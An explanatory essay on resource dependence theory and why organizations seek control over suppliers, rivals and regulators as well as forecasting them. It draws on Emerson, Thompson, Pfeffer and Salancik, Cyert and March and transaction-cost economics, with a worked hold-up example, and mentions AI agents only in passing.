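# Resource dependence theory and control as a response to uncertainty, in firms and in AI agents

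## What does it mean for an organization to depend on its environment?

Resource dependence theory is a branch of organization theory that explains what firms, hospitals and universities do by looking at who controls the things they need. It took shape in the 1970s. Its best-known claim is that organizations try to gain some control over suppliers, rivals and governments as well as adjusting to them.

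Suppose a manufacturer buys a vital part from a single supplier, competes with one strong rival and needs a licence from one regulator to sell at all. All three belong to the manufacturer's environment, which is everything outside the firm that affects whether it reaches its goals, including its customers, its banks and the weather. The manufacturer depends on the supplier because it needs something the supplier controls and would have trouble getting it elsewhere. It depends on the regulator for the same reason. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who gave the theory its standard statement in 1978, measured how critical a resource is by whether the organization could keep functioning without it. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains that a critical resource may make up a very small part of total costs, so the licence could be critical even if its fee were trivial.

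The rival is an odder case, because it supplies nothing. It matters because it gives the manufacturer's customers somewhere else to go.

Early writers on management knew that outsiders mattered but seldom built them into their models. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", conceded in 1911 that a company's success often depends more on its location, finances or patents than on how it runs the shop, but he continued to focus on shop management. This approach in effect treated the organization as a closed system, a machine whose output depends on how well its parts fit together. In the 1960s theorists began to treat organizations as open systems, which survive only by taking in resources from outside and sending out what they make.

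James D. Thompson's book *Organizations in Action* (1967) joined the two views. In Thompson's account, every complex organization has a technical core, such as an assembly line, which managers would like to run as if it were closed to the environment. The environment keeps disturbing it, so they put buffers such as warehouses in between. In *Reducing Uncertainty*, Kamps and Pólos (1999) rewrote the central argument in formal logic and checked it with an automated theorem prover. Their proof starts from the premise that an organization tries to reduce uncertainty for any part of itself that it judges by how rationally that part performs. It judges its technical core this way, so it tries to reduce uncertainty for the core. From the full set of assumptions, Kamps and Pólos also derived a conclusion Thompson had not spelled out, that organizations try to reduce the constraints in their environment.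 The proof shows what the assumptions imply, but data are needed to test whether real firms behave that way.

### Power as the other side's dependence

To explain how much power the supplier has over the manufacturer, most later work builds on *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Emerson (1962). Emerson objected that researchers kept ranking people and groups by how powerful they were, as if power were a possession. He thought the statement "X has power" was empty unless it specified over whom. The manufacturer may dictate terms to a small packaging firm, for example, yet accept whatever the parts supplier asks.

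Emerson therefore started from dependence. One party's dependence on another rises with how much it cares about the goals the other can help or hinder, and falls with how easily it can reach those goals some other way. Emerson gave no formula for combining the two, and left that to be settled by observation. The cost of the alternatives counts too. A second supplier that needs a year of testing before its parts are safe to use is only half an alternative. Power is then the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other, and Emerson set it equal to the other's dependence:

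P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Power in this sense is a potential, so a supplier that has never raised its price can still have it. Nobody will observe it until the supplier demands something the manufacturer would rather refuse. In two experiments that Emerson reported, people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. The results support both parts of the definition of dependence, though for individuals in groups rather than for firms.

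Because dependence runs both ways, two quantities describe any pair. Power imbalance is the difference between the parties' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum. The names come from Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*. Emerson called them "power advantage" and "cohesion", and took an average where later authors take a sum, which changes only the scale. One quantity can change without the other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors, which could not readily get car bodies in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher sold mainly to General Motors. In a pair like that, the imbalance may be small even though each side depends heavily on the other. Emerson insisted that equal power does not cancel out, since each party can still do the other a great deal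 of harm.

### Four ways to rebalance

Emerson argued that unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker one then looks for a way to correct the imbalance. The definition of dependence allows exactly four ways to do this, because the weaker party can reduce its own dependence or increase the other's, and each dependence has two components.

The manufacturer can counter its supplier's power by wanting the part less, for example by redesigning the product around a more common component or dropping the product line. It can also cultivate other sources, which Davis and Cobb describe as standard practice in manufacturing. Two other options make the supplier more dependent on the manufacturer. The first is to make its custom more attractive, which Emerson called giving status, using examples that range from prestige to money. The manufacturer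 could offer a "preferred partner" title, which costs almost nothing, or promise large, steady orders, which costs more. The second is to deny the supplier other customers. Emerson identified this operation with coalitions and saw the labour movement as a case of it. If the manufacturer forms a purchasing group with the part's other buyers, the supplier faces a single customer and can no longer play the buyers off against each other.

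The same moves are harder to make against the regulator. The manufacturer cannot apply to a second regulator unless it moves the business abroad. It could shift towards products that need no licence, or join its rival in a trade association so that the regulator has to deal with the industry as a whole. It could perhaps become the regulator's best source of technical data, which would give the regulator some reason to maintain the relationship. To deal with the rival, the manufacturer needs to rebalance its relationship with customers. They depend on it more if it offers something they value and cannot get from the rival, or if it buys the rival and so removes the alternative.

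All four operations shrink the imbalance, but they affect mutual dependence differently. Emerson illustrated two of them with invented numbers for a five-member group. The group depends on its most valued member at level 5, and that member, who would be welcome elsewhere, depends on the group at level 1. Status raises the member's dependence to 5, so the imbalance falls from 4 to 0 and the sum of the two dependences rises from 6 to 10. The least valued member depends on the group at level 5, while the group depends on that member at level 1. When this member loses interest in the group, the member's dependence drops to 1, so the imbalance again falls from 4 to 0, but the sum falls from 6 to 2. Similarly, a manufacturer can balance its relation with a supplier by tying the supplier closer or by designing the supplier's part out of its product, but the second approach leaves little of the relation.

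Emerson also described "cost reduction," in which the weaker party makes giving in less painful without rebalancing the relationship. If the supplier insists on payment in advance, for example, the manufacturer can arrange cheaper credit. That demand then hurts less, but the supplier is as free as before to make another. Emerson acknowledged that the scheme alone is not enough to predict which reaction will occur, and that a prediction has to rest on the conditions of the particular case. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to know when firms seek control.

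### Three kinds of uncertainty

On Nienhüser's reading of resource dependence theory, an organization has to act only when it is uncertain about something critical on which it depends. A firm can easily live with depending on a supplier that always delivers on time and at the agreed price. It also has little reason to act on uncertainty about something minor, such as whether the price of office plants will double.

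Milliken (1987), in *Three Types of Perceived Uncertainty About the Environment*, distinguished three kinds of uncertainty that earlier questionnaires had lumped together. State uncertainty is the inability to tell what the environment will do, such as whether a regulator will tighten its safety standard next year. Effect uncertainty is the inability to tell what such a change would mean for one's own organization. For example, a manufacturer may not know whether a tighter standard would ruin it or its rival. Response uncertainty is not knowing which options exist (redesign, appeal, withdraw from the market) or what each would achieve.

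The distinction had a practical motive, because managers' reported uncertainty did not closely match the measured volatility of their industries. Milliken thought this was partly because questionnaires mixed the three types of uncertainty. In *A conversation on uncertainty in managerial and organizational cognition* (Huff, Milliken and colleagues, 2016), Milliken later explained that only state uncertainty should be expected to track volatility, since the other two types depend on an organization's particular position. Effect uncertainty may even be highest when state uncertainty is lowest. Once the regulator publishes the new standard and its date, for example, the manufacturer knows what is coming but starts to worry about whether it can comply.

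The evidence that managers experience three separate kinds of uncertainty is suggestive but limited. For *Perceived trends and uncertainty in the hotel industry*, Sund asked fifteen managers to pick the ten biggest trends in their business and rate their uncertainty about them. They were generally least unsure about the trends themselves, more unsure about the effects, and most unsure about how to respond. This order would make sense if uncertainty builds from one step to the next, but fifteen managers in one industry are not enough to establish that. More than twenty years after Milliken's article, Ashill and Jobber (2009) noted in *Measuring State, Effect, and Response Uncertainty* that nobody had yet fully developed and tested scales for the three kinds, and set out to do so.

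Each kind of uncertainty calls for a different remedy. Gibbons and Chung (1995), in *Defining Uncertainty*, summarize Milliken's advice as more scanning and forecasting for state uncertainty, careful analysis of threats and opportunities for effect uncertainty, and further analysis or imitation of leading competitors for response uncertainty. Forecasting therefore helps mainly with state uncertainty. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because judging what a response would achieve also involves prediction. Still, a manufacturer could forecast the new standard perfectly and not know whether a redesigned product would sell.

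Forecasting has limits even for state uncertainty. Gibbons and Chung distinguish between knowing the odds of each outcome, knowing only which outcomes are possible, and not knowing even that. In their example, the American corn-milling industry, estimates of demand made in 1972 ranged from 2.5 billion to 10 billion pounds. Planners knew what they were uncertain about, and more research could narrow the range. But they could not have assigned a probability to a new process that nobody in the industry had heard of, even one that would make existing plants obsolete. For events that no one has thought of, Gibbons and Chung recommend flexibility over prediction.

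*On Mitigability of Uncertainty and the Choice Between Predictive and Nonpredictive Strategy* adds a further limit by distinguishing ignorance of facts that one could find out from true indeterminacy, which inquiry cannot remove. An accountant can look up the supplier's debts, but if the regulator's decision really is still open, there may be nothing yet to find out.

### Forecasting, buffering, adapting and control

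Suppose the manufacturer fears that its supplier will stop delivering. It can respond in four ways, and in practice it will probably mix them.

Forecasting means improving the manufacturer's estimate of what will happen, for example by following the supplier's accounts or wage negotiations. This doesn't change the risk of a stoppage. Buffering means shielding operations from the shock, most simply by keeping three months' stock of the part. A stoppage at the supplier is just as likely, but production can continue for a while. Adapting means changing the manufacturer's own operations to suit the circumstances, for instance with a production line that can take a substitute part. Control means changing what will happen or who decides it. A long-term contract with penalties is a mild form, and buying the supplier outright is a strong one. Making deliveries steadier also counts as control, even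 if the manufacturer doesn't choose the outcome.

Most of these appear in Thompson's book. In the propositions that Kamps and Pólos quote, organizations first seal off and buffer their technical core, then smooth out the flow of inputs and outputs, then anticipate and adapt to whatever they could not buffer or smooth, and resort to rationing when all of that fails. Smoothing is already partly a form of control, since a manufacturer that discounts orders placed in slow months is changing the demand it faces as well as preparing for it. Thompson's next chapter goes further, opening with the proposition that organizations seek to minimize the power others have over them, as listed by Nickols (2019) in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*.

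Emerson's operations can also be divided into adaptation and control. Designing the part out of the product is adaptation. The other three, even signing up a second supplier, count as control because they change who decides whether the part arrives and on what terms.

Wiltbank, Dew and colleagues (2006) argue in *What to do next?* that prediction and control are independent, so a firm may succeed by shaping events it never tried to predict. The example of a manufacturer buying its supplier partly supports this, since the manufacturer no longer has to guess whether the supplier will favour another customer. Similarly, even an excellent forecast of a strike does not prevent the strike. But prediction and control are not completely independent, because buying the supplier has uncertain results, and the buyer has to form some view of what ownership will achieve before paying for it.

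Control also tends to be expensive and hard to undo. The manufacturer that buys its supplier ties up capital and takes on the supplier's debts, disputes and dependences, while a forecast is often cheap and doesn't commit the manufacturer to anything. A theory of control therefore needs to explain when and why a firm in this position would choose control over forecasting. The question applies equally to an AI agent, a program that acts towards a goal in surroundings it cannot fully predict.

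## Why would a firm seek control rather than better forecasts?

A firm may seek control because forecasting is too demanding for its managers. Richard Cyert and James March made this argument in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a book about how companies make decisions in practice. They thought real firms practiced what they called uncertainty avoidance. This is less demanding than working out the odds of future events and picking the action with the best expected result, as economists usually assumed firms did. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists uncertainty avoidance as one of their four main concepts, along with quasi-resolution of conflict (departments keep goals that clash), problem-driven search and organizational learning.

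A firm can avoid long-range forecasts by reacting to short-run feedback. The manufacturer from the earlier examples doesn't need to predict next year's demand for each product if it watches its stock and raises output when it starts to run low. This works as long as problems arrive slowly enough to fix after they appear, but it works badly when a supplier closes overnight.

Reacting also does little about other parties' choices. The rival's price depends partly on what it expects the manufacturer to charge, so the manufacturer would have to forecast the rival's forecast. In Cyert and March's account, firms avoid this problem by arranging a "negotiated environment" of contracts, plans and customary practices. If every firm in a trade sets its prices by adding the same customary margin to cost, each can work out roughly what the others will charge. Cyert and March did not think this usually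 required a secret agreement, since shared custom could produce much the same stability. This is a mild form of control, because it makes the rival's price steadier without letting the manufacturer choose it.

### Thompson: from protecting the core to seeking power

In Thompson's sequence of buffering, smoothing, forecasting and rationing, forecasting comes third, to handle what stocks and smoothing have failed to absorb. Rationing, such as sharing out scarce output among customers, comes last. In the passage that Kamps and Pólos quote, Thompson called it "an unhappy solution" because a plant that has to ration is not running at its best.

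Kamps and Pólos sorted the measures by what they act on. Buffering and forecasting reduce a disturbance inside the organization, while smoothing reduces it in the environment. They added "negotiating" to Thompson's list, a response that reduces fixed constraints in the environment, such as a new law. They found support for it in research showing that American employers collectively shaped what counted as compliance with equal-employment laws. Rationing did not follow from their assumptions, because it deals with the effects of a disturbance without reducing the disturbance itself.

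Thompson's next chapter is about power over whatever these measures leave exposed. Nickols reproduces its propositions about which move a firm will make. If the manufacturer has one possible supplier and the supplier has few other customers, Thompson expected them to sign a contract. If the contract doesn't give enough power, he expected them to coalesce, which means acting jointly in some or all matters. If the only supplier sells to hundreds of small buyers, a contract on good terms is harder to get, and he expected the manufacturer, as the weaker side, to co-opt the supplier by giving it a share in the manufacturer's decisions.

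Thompson also proposed that a firm constrained in several directions will seek more power in the remaining ones. A manufacturer that can influence neither its regulator nor its only supplier may press harder on its distributors, even though they didn't cause the problem. Finally, he expected organizations to bring in-house the activities that would be "crucial contingencies" if outsiders ran them. For a firm whose work passes through a fixed sequence of stages, as on an assembly line, this means vertical integration, or owning an earlier or later stage of the chain.

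### Pfeffer and Salancik: who can make demands, and why managers resist

Thompson asked how an organization could protect its core, whereas *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) examines which outsiders can make the organization do what they want.

An organization depends on an outsider only if the outsider controls something critical, meaning something the organization could not function without. Sales can be critical as well as supplies, so a manufacturer with one dominant customer may depend on that customer as heavily as on any supplier.

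The outsider also needs discretion, meaning a say in what happens to the resource. AcaWiki's short summary of *The external control of organizations* mentions possession and access as sources of discretion. For example, the supplier owns the parts, but a port operator may decide whether they arrive on time. If the law requires a supplier to serve every buyer at a published price, the supplier loses most of its discretion, and therefore most of its power, even though its product is still vital.

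Control of the resource must also be concentrated among a few holders. If ten firms sell an equally good part, none of them can demand much, however badly the manufacturer needs it. A resource gives its holder strong power over the manufacturer only when it is important, the holder can decide who gets it, and substitutes are scarce.

Dependence of this kind becomes pressing when there is also uncertainty. In an example retold on AcaWiki, two buyers compete for one supplier's output and buy in unpredictable amounts. Pfeffer and Salancik expected the three to find a way to coordinate. Better forecasts would help each of them cope with the swings in purchases, but all three would gain more if purchases became steady.

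The firm could instead comply with what the powerful party wants. The book's two case studies suggest that dependent firms often do. Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more return to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. American defence contractors that relied more on government business replied more favourably to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required affirmative action. Both results are correlations and concern governments. They support the claim that outsiders control organizations, but don't show that organizations resist that control.

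The argument for resisting demands is that giving in invites more of them. As Nienhüser reads Pfeffer and Salancik, outsiders judge their chances by how earlier attempts turned out. This is probably the book's best reason for preferring control to forecasting. Suppose the manufacturer predicts exactly what its supplier will ask for next spring, sets the money aside and pays. Although the forecast was perfect, the supplier has learned that the manufacturer will give in to its demands.

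Forecasts are also unreliable in this account because people inside the firm make them. Pfeffer and Salancik held that managers' training and past experience shape how they see the environment, and that power inside a firm goes to the departments that can handle its most pressing outside problems. When the law is changing quickly, for example, the legal department gains influence. A powerful department has little reason to look for signs that its speciality no longer matters, and Nienhüser notes that it will try to influence what information the firm collects. But the same bias must affect what managers choose to control, so a firm run by lawyers may spend heavily on influencing its regulator when its main problem is losing customers.

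### Five tactics and the dependences they create

*Resource Dependence Theory* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009) lists five ways Pfeffer and Salancik said firms could reduce dependence: mergers and vertical integration, joint ventures and other ties between organizations, boards of directors, political action, and executive succession. Davis and Cobb summarize the advice as choosing the least constraining arrangement that still reduces uncertainty and dependence. This advice assumes that every arrangement constrains the firm that uses it. To influence another party, a firm has to commit money, share information or give up some of its own freedom, and each of these gives someone else new power over it.

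A firm can merge with a supplier or customer to control an exchange it needs, with a competitor to gain dominance and reduce uncertainty from competition, or with unrelated businesses so that it depends less on any single partner. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations* gives the example of a car maker that buys an iron mine. The car maker is unlikely to be good at mining, so the purchase makes more sense as a way to secure iron than as a way to raise profit. The car maker now needs miners, mining equipment and perhaps a railway, and it may need a bank to finance the purchase. It can give the mine's managers orders, but it still depends on them, and by Pfeffer and Salancik's own logic they will gain power inside the company because they control something critical.

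Mergers are also slow to undo. Thompson had already warned that an organization that commits future resources to solving a present problem will be less able to adapt later. If car makers switch to aluminium, the one that bought the iron mine will depend on demand for iron.

Economists usually explained joint ventures as a way to share risk and raise capital. Pfeffer and Salancik added that partners exchange information and so become more predictable to each other. Trade associations do something similar at less cost, and they can also lobby or set common standards. However, these ties also reveal a firm's information to its partner. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) cites work by Katila and colleagues on new companies that risked having their ideas stolen when they took money from established corporations.

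A firm can invite an executive from a bank or important supplier onto its board, hoping the newcomer will acquire a stake in the firm's survival. This is called co-optation, an idea that comes from Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency. Davis and Cobb describe the bargain as trading sovereignty for support. A manufacturer may get easier credit from a banker on its board, but the banker now sees its plans and votes on them.

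**Political action.** When a firm cannot acquire or ally with the organization that constrains it, it can try to change the rules. Davis and Cobb describe how a large Michigan real estate company, facing an unwanted takeover bid from an out-of-state rival, persuaded the state legislature to pass a law that blocked the bid, allegedly to save local jobs. The company avoided the takeover, but its independence then depended partly on a law that later legislators could repeal.

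**Executive succession.** The board can replace the chief executive with someone better suited to the firm's main problem, such as a former regulator if the problem is licences. It can also dismiss an executive mainly to show investors that it is doing something, even if little changes. Succession fits the list poorly because Pfeffer and Salancik also treated it as the channel through which outsiders control the organization. A powerful lender, for example, may help choose the new chief executive. The firm then depends on that person's contacts and judgement, and people in power tend to appoint others like themselves.

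The tactics can still be rational despite these side effects. The manufacturer may reasonably exchange a dangerous dependence on one supplier for several small dependences on miners, banks and railways. But because of the side effects, counting a firm's acquisitions or well-connected directors doesn't measure how much control it has gained.

### Four motives that the theory runs together

Davis and Cobb write that the people who run organizations seek survival, autonomy and stable exchange, and elsewhere add self-aggrandizement. These motives often lead to the same action. Buying a supplier may protect the firm, steady its deliveries, free it from someone else's demands and give its chief executive a bigger company to run. But the motives have different implications for forecasting.

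If managers care about survival, they should seek control over any resource whose loss could close the firm, even if it costs little. They should tolerate large but harmless fluctuations and accept considerable outside interference in return for safety. A forecast is useful to them when it leaves enough time to avoid the danger.

Managers who want to plan would try to deal with unsteady supplies even when the firm's survival is not at risk. They might accept a somewhat higher average price in exchange for a fixed one. Forecasting could satisfy this motive better than it could the others. If the manufacturer knew a year ahead exactly how many parts would arrive each week, it could draw up its schedule almost as well as if it owned the supplier.

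Better forecasts, however, do not give a firm autonomy. A firm that values autonomy objects to the supplier making the decision, even if it knows what the supplier will decide. It should therefore resist a powerful partner even when that partner is completely predictable. This fits poorly with the claim, which Nienhüser finds in Pfeffer and Salancik, that dependence forces a firm to act only when uncertainty comes with it. Either managers want autonomy as a way to avoid nasty surprises, and should accept a powerful partner that is predictable, or they want it for its own sake and will act even without uncertainty.

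The theory departs furthest from standard economics in suggesting that managers seek control for their own benefit. In Jaquette's summary, managers pursue stability, survival and perks, whereas economists expected them to pursue profit. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that mergers might bring little benefit to shareholders or consumers. If managers seek control for themselves, we would expect them to buy companies even when the owners lose by it, especially where owners supervise them loosely. We would also expect them to fight takeovers that would save the business but eliminate their jobs. Davis and Cobb point out that the new law protected the jobs of the Michigan company's managers, among others.

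Two hypothetical offers help distinguish the motives. Suppose the manufacturer's supplier offers an exclusive ten-year contract at a fixed price. A manager concerned with survival or planning would probably sign, while one concerned with autonomy would hesitate to commit for so long. Now suppose a large, healthy customer offers to buy the manufacturer and keep all its factories running under new management. The factories would be safer and their orders steadier, so planning and survival (of the business, if not of the separate firm) both favour acceptance. Autonomy and the managers' own interest favour refusal. If the buyer also offers the managers a large enough payment to leave, their own interest favours acceptance, while autonomy still favours refusal.

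American corporate history offers some support for the managerial motive, though it doesn't separate that motive from others. Pfeffer and Salancik wrote at a time when large firms were buying unrelated businesses. According to Davis and Cobb, firms that had diversified in this way were very likely to be taken over in the 1980s, and takeovers hit nearly a third of the 500 largest American companies of 1980. By the 1990s, layoffs, spin-offs and outsourcing had replaced diversification as the leading strategies. This is consistent with managers building empires until owners were able to stop them. But antitrust policy also changed. Strict enforcement in the 1960s and 1970s had left diversification as the main way to expand by merger, and looser enforcement in the 1980s made it easier to buy competitors. Even managers who cared only about securing their firm's supplies and sales might therefore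 have moved away from diversification.

### Prediction and control as separate choices

The writers discussed so far treat forecasting as one response to uncertainty among several. Wiltbank and colleagues hold that prediction and control are independent, and they classified approaches to strategy into four types by how much each emphasizes prediction and how much it emphasizes control.

| | Little emphasis on control | Strong emphasis on control |
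|---|---|---|
| **Strong emphasis on prediction** | Planning | Visionary |
| **Little emphasis on prediction** | Adaptive | Transformative |

As a planner, the manufacturer would estimate demand and part prices for the next five years and build a factory to match those estimates, taking the market as given. An adaptive manufacturer would make short production runs, watch the orders and change course quickly, much like Cyert and March's firm reacting to feedback. A visionary one would decide that electric models will dominate in ten years and try to make that happen by buying a battery maker and pressing for charging stations.

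In the less familiar transformative approach, the manufacturer might bring together its supplier and two customers, each of whom commits some money or equipment to a new product. None of them has a sales forecast for it. The product depends on who joins and what they bring, and the customers' commitments create part of the demand that a planner would have tried to estimate. Sarasvathy's *Effectuation* describes this kind of strategy as minimizing the use of predictive information and turning control itself into strategy. She presents it as a complement to predictive methods.

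*Outlines of a behavioral theory of the entrepreneurial firm* draws a similar contrast between new ventures and the established companies that Cyert and March studied. In the article, entrepreneurs achieve control and transform their environments, while established firms manage expectations and act within existing environments. This division is useful but too sharp, because established firms also change their environment when they agree on customary margins or sign long contracts, as Cyert and March had described.

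Resource dependence theory fits mostly in the right-hand column, but not neatly into one cell. Pfeffer and Salancik told managers to map the parties around the firm, find out what each wants and judge how much pressure each can apply. This requires information, but more about the present than the future. The manufacturer can know that its supplier has no competitors, and act on that, without knowing what the supplier will charge in three years.

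The two-by-two scheme is a classification, so the manufacturer can't use it to decide which cell to choose. The scheme also has no obvious place for buffering. A warehouse full of parts protects the manufacturer during a strike, whether or not the strike was predictable, but doesn't give the manufacturer any influence over the strikers.

### Is resource dependence theory only a metaphor?

In 1976 Pfeffer and the sociologist Howard Aldrich predicted that resource dependence theory would outdo its rivals. For a few years it did. By 1982 scholars had cited *The External Control of Organizations* more often than the founding works of its two main competitors combined. Those competitors were organizational ecology, which explains change mostly by which organizations survive, and new institutional theory, which explains it by pressure to conform to what society regards as proper. Both had overtaken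 resource dependence by the end of the 1980s, and in 2003 Pfeffer complained that his theory had shrunk to a "metaphorical statement about organizations".

Wry and colleagues tested that complaint by reading 1,772 articles that cited the book, from 29 journals in management, psychology and sociology, to see how deeply they engaged with the theory. They found that 1,442 did not engage with it, and typically cited the book in passing to support the idea that power or resources matter. Only 88 tested the theory's arguments, while another 48 made an empirical contribution and 22 a theoretical one. These four figures add up to 1,600 rather than 1,772, but Pfeffer was largely right about how his colleagues used the book, since the share that did not engage with the theory is about 81% or 90%, depending on which total one uses.

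Wry and colleagues nevertheless defended the theory, reporting that its predictions had done well in most of the areas where researchers tested them, with boards of directors as the main exception. They also argued that bad logic doesn't explain why the theory is neglected, since critics find rival theories just as vague in places and those theories still attract large research programmes. This is a fair point about why some theories are more popular than others, but it doesn't make resource dependence theory any more precise.

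More interestingly, they argue that most readers, and to some extent Pfeffer and Salancik themselves, had dropped the theory's most distinctive idea. The early chapters describe an organization facing conflicting demands from many others, so that satisfying one may anger another. The later chapters, which present the well-known tactics, mostly consider one relationship at a time. The manufacturer's regulator may want slower, more careful production while its largest customer wants faster delivery. Merging with the customer would settle one demand but perhaps worsen the conflict with the regulator. A theory that dealt with such cases would offer more than a reminder that resources matter, but researchers would still have to develop it.

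Nienhüser's criticism bears more directly on the charge that the theory is hard to refute, which is separate from the charge that it is cited carelessly. Pfeffer and Salancik listed many possible responses to pressure without working out systematically when an organization will choose each one. If the manufacturer complies with its supplier, hides information from it, finds a second source or buys it, any of these can count as managing dependence, so the choice among tactics is mostly not testable. The broad claim can still be tested, because it would count against the theory if firms ignored suppliers that are both critical and unpredictable, or directed their mergers and alliances at parties on whom they hardly depend.

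Thompson's account was easier to test on this point, because he tied contracts, co-optation and coalition to particular distributions of power. Later researchers have added some similar conditions. Wry and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Beckman and others that compared shortages affecting a whole industry with those affecting one firm. Firms tended to deepen their ties with crucial providers when the shortage was industry-wide, and to look for new partners when it affected only them. The opposite result would have been evidence against that prediction.

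The mixture of motives also makes the theory hard to test. A defender can explain the manufacturer's decision to sign the ten-year contract by its wish for stability, or a decision to refuse by its wish for autonomy. Researchers can avoid this problem only by deciding, before they look at the data, which motive they are testing and which choice would count against it.

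## Why does transaction-cost economics expect firms to buy their suppliers?

Transaction-cost economics explains ownership by comparing the cost of trading with an outsider to the cost of doing the same work inside the firm. A transaction cost is the cost of finding, agreeing, policing and adjusting an exchange. On this account, the manufacturer buys its supplier when that is the cheaper way to get parts, not because it wants to avoid depending on others.

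Transaction-cost economics goes back to *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which Coase asked why firms exist. Economists of the time described an economy directed by prices, in which workers and materials move to wherever they earn most. But within a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. If prices coordinate people so well, there would seem to be little reason to set up organizations that run on orders.

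Coase argued that using markets is costly because buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long contract would save some of this cost, but a buyer cannot forecast exactly what it will want years ahead. The contract therefore sets only the limits of what the other party must do, and the buyer decides the details later. When a buyer directs people or resources this way, as an employer does, the result is a firm. By this logic, a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as organizing it outside.

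Uncertainty was thus part of the theory from the start, and Coase thought firms were unlikely to arise without it. But he also thought that frequent price changes probably raise the cost of managing work inside a firm more than the cost of using the market. That would make firms smaller in industries where prices change often.

Coase considered the desire for power as an explanation and rejected it. People who wanted to direct others for its own sake would pay to do it, but most bosses are paid to direct, though he allowed that some small shopkeepers were said to earn less than their assistants. The argument is weaker for a large company whose managers do not own it, because they can buy control with the shareholders' money.

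### Three conditions that make contracts expensive

The idea of transaction costs was at first too flexible, because economists could find one to explain any arrangement after the fact. Oliver Williamson tried to say in advance which exchanges belong inside a firm. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), starts from limited foresight, or "bounded rationality": nobody can think of everything, so every complex contract has gaps. He adds that some people will exploit a gap when enough money is at stake. He thought most people do what they say most of the time, but contracts also have to work when someone doesn't.

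The remaining condition is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular trading relationship. A die that stamps the door of a single car model is highly specific. So is a plant next to one customer's factory, or a skill that workers learn by making one customer's product.

Gaps in a contract cause trouble when one partner exploits them and the other cannot leave without cost. They do little harm if the partners fill them fairly or can leave at no cost. The manufacturer may have had twenty bidders before it signed, but once the winner has built special tooling, neither side can easily replace the other.

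### A worked example of hold-up

Suppose the supplier spends 100 on tooling for the manufacturer's part, and the tooling would be worth 30 to anyone else. The manufacturer has promised to pay 100 more than the supplier's running costs over the tooling's life, so the supplier just breaks even. Once the tooling is in place, the supplier would accept anything above 30 rather than walk away, so the other 70 is open to renegotiation. The manufacturer can plead a bad year and ask for new terms, a tactic called a hold-up. If it captures half of the 70, the supplier collects 65 on an investment of 100.

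A supplier that expects the manufacturer to force the price down later may turn down the order or charge more at the outset. It may also build standard tooling that would fetch 90 elsewhere but makes a worse part, which is a loss even though nobody has cheated. The supplier can also threaten the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has no other source at short notice, the supplier can claim that its costs have risen and demand a higher price.

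*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a similar example of a printing press. A publisher pays the press's owner $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers running costs, and the owner could earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day by moving the press elsewhere. The publisher could therefore cut its payment by up to $3,000 a day before the owner would do better to move the press. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down only to about that level, so just $2,000 is at risk. The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Books are less urgent to print than newspapers, so presses anywhere in the country can compete for the work.

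The two sides could sign a contract that fixes the price for the tooling's whole life and sets a penalty for breaking the agreement. Or the manufacturer could pay for the tooling and leave it in the supplier's plant, an arrangement that Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, recalled American businessmen describing to him in 1932. The supplier then has no investment in the tooling to lose, but the manufacturer has to trust it to look after the equipment. Contracts cost money to write, monitor and take to court, and a lawsuit may come too late, as when the owner of a newspaper's press threatens to remove it the next day. Contracts are also rigid, so if the manufacturer redesigns its product in the third year, the old terms may suit neither side.

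In **a long-term relationship**, the manufacturer will keep its word if cheating would cost it more in future business than it gains today. Suppose the supplier's terms are worth 10 a year more to the manufacturer than anyone else's, and the manufacturer discounts the future at 10% a year. If it expects the relationship to last indefinitely, that advantage is worth 100 today, more than the maximum of 70 it could extract by cheating. If it expects only five more years, the advantage is worth about 38, and the supplier can no longer rely on the promise. This remedy doesn't require lawyers, but someone has to provide the 10 a year, and the remedy weakens as the relationship nears its end.

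If the manufacturer buys the supplier, it no longer has to haggle with a separate company over the 70. The owner can settle a disagreement by giving an order, and courts will generally refuse to hear a dispute between two divisions of the same firm. The merger removes the hold-up problem, but the 70 is still at risk if customers stop wanting the product.

Buying a supplier also weakens the incentive to keep its costs down, because its former owners worked for their own profit and are now salaried managers. The manufacturer could promise to let them keep their division's earnings and to step in only when coordination would help. Williamson argued that such promises do not hold, because the manufacturer controls the accounts and can shift profit towards itself, while the managers can neglect equipment they no longer own. He also used this argument to explain why one giant firm does not do everything.

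### Where uncertainty enters

Whether a firm should buy its supplier depends on how the cost of contracting compares with the cost of ownership. Klein and colleagues' crucial, explicit assumption is that contracting costs generally rise faster than ownership costs as more value is exposed. In a made-up example, a contract costs 2 plus a fraction of the exposed amount. The fraction is 0.1 in a calm market and 0.3 in a turbulent one, because turbulence opens more gaps in the contract. Ownership always costs 12.

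| Exposed amount | Contract, calm market | Contract, turbulent market | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 70 | 9 | 23 | 12 |

The manufacturer should buy its supplier only when specialized tooling leaves 70 exposed and the market is turbulent. Uncertainty increases the danger from specific assets, so it gives no reason to buy the supplier when nothing is exposed. If the tooling is generic and the supplier demands more, the manufacturer should switch to another supplier, however unpredictable the market.

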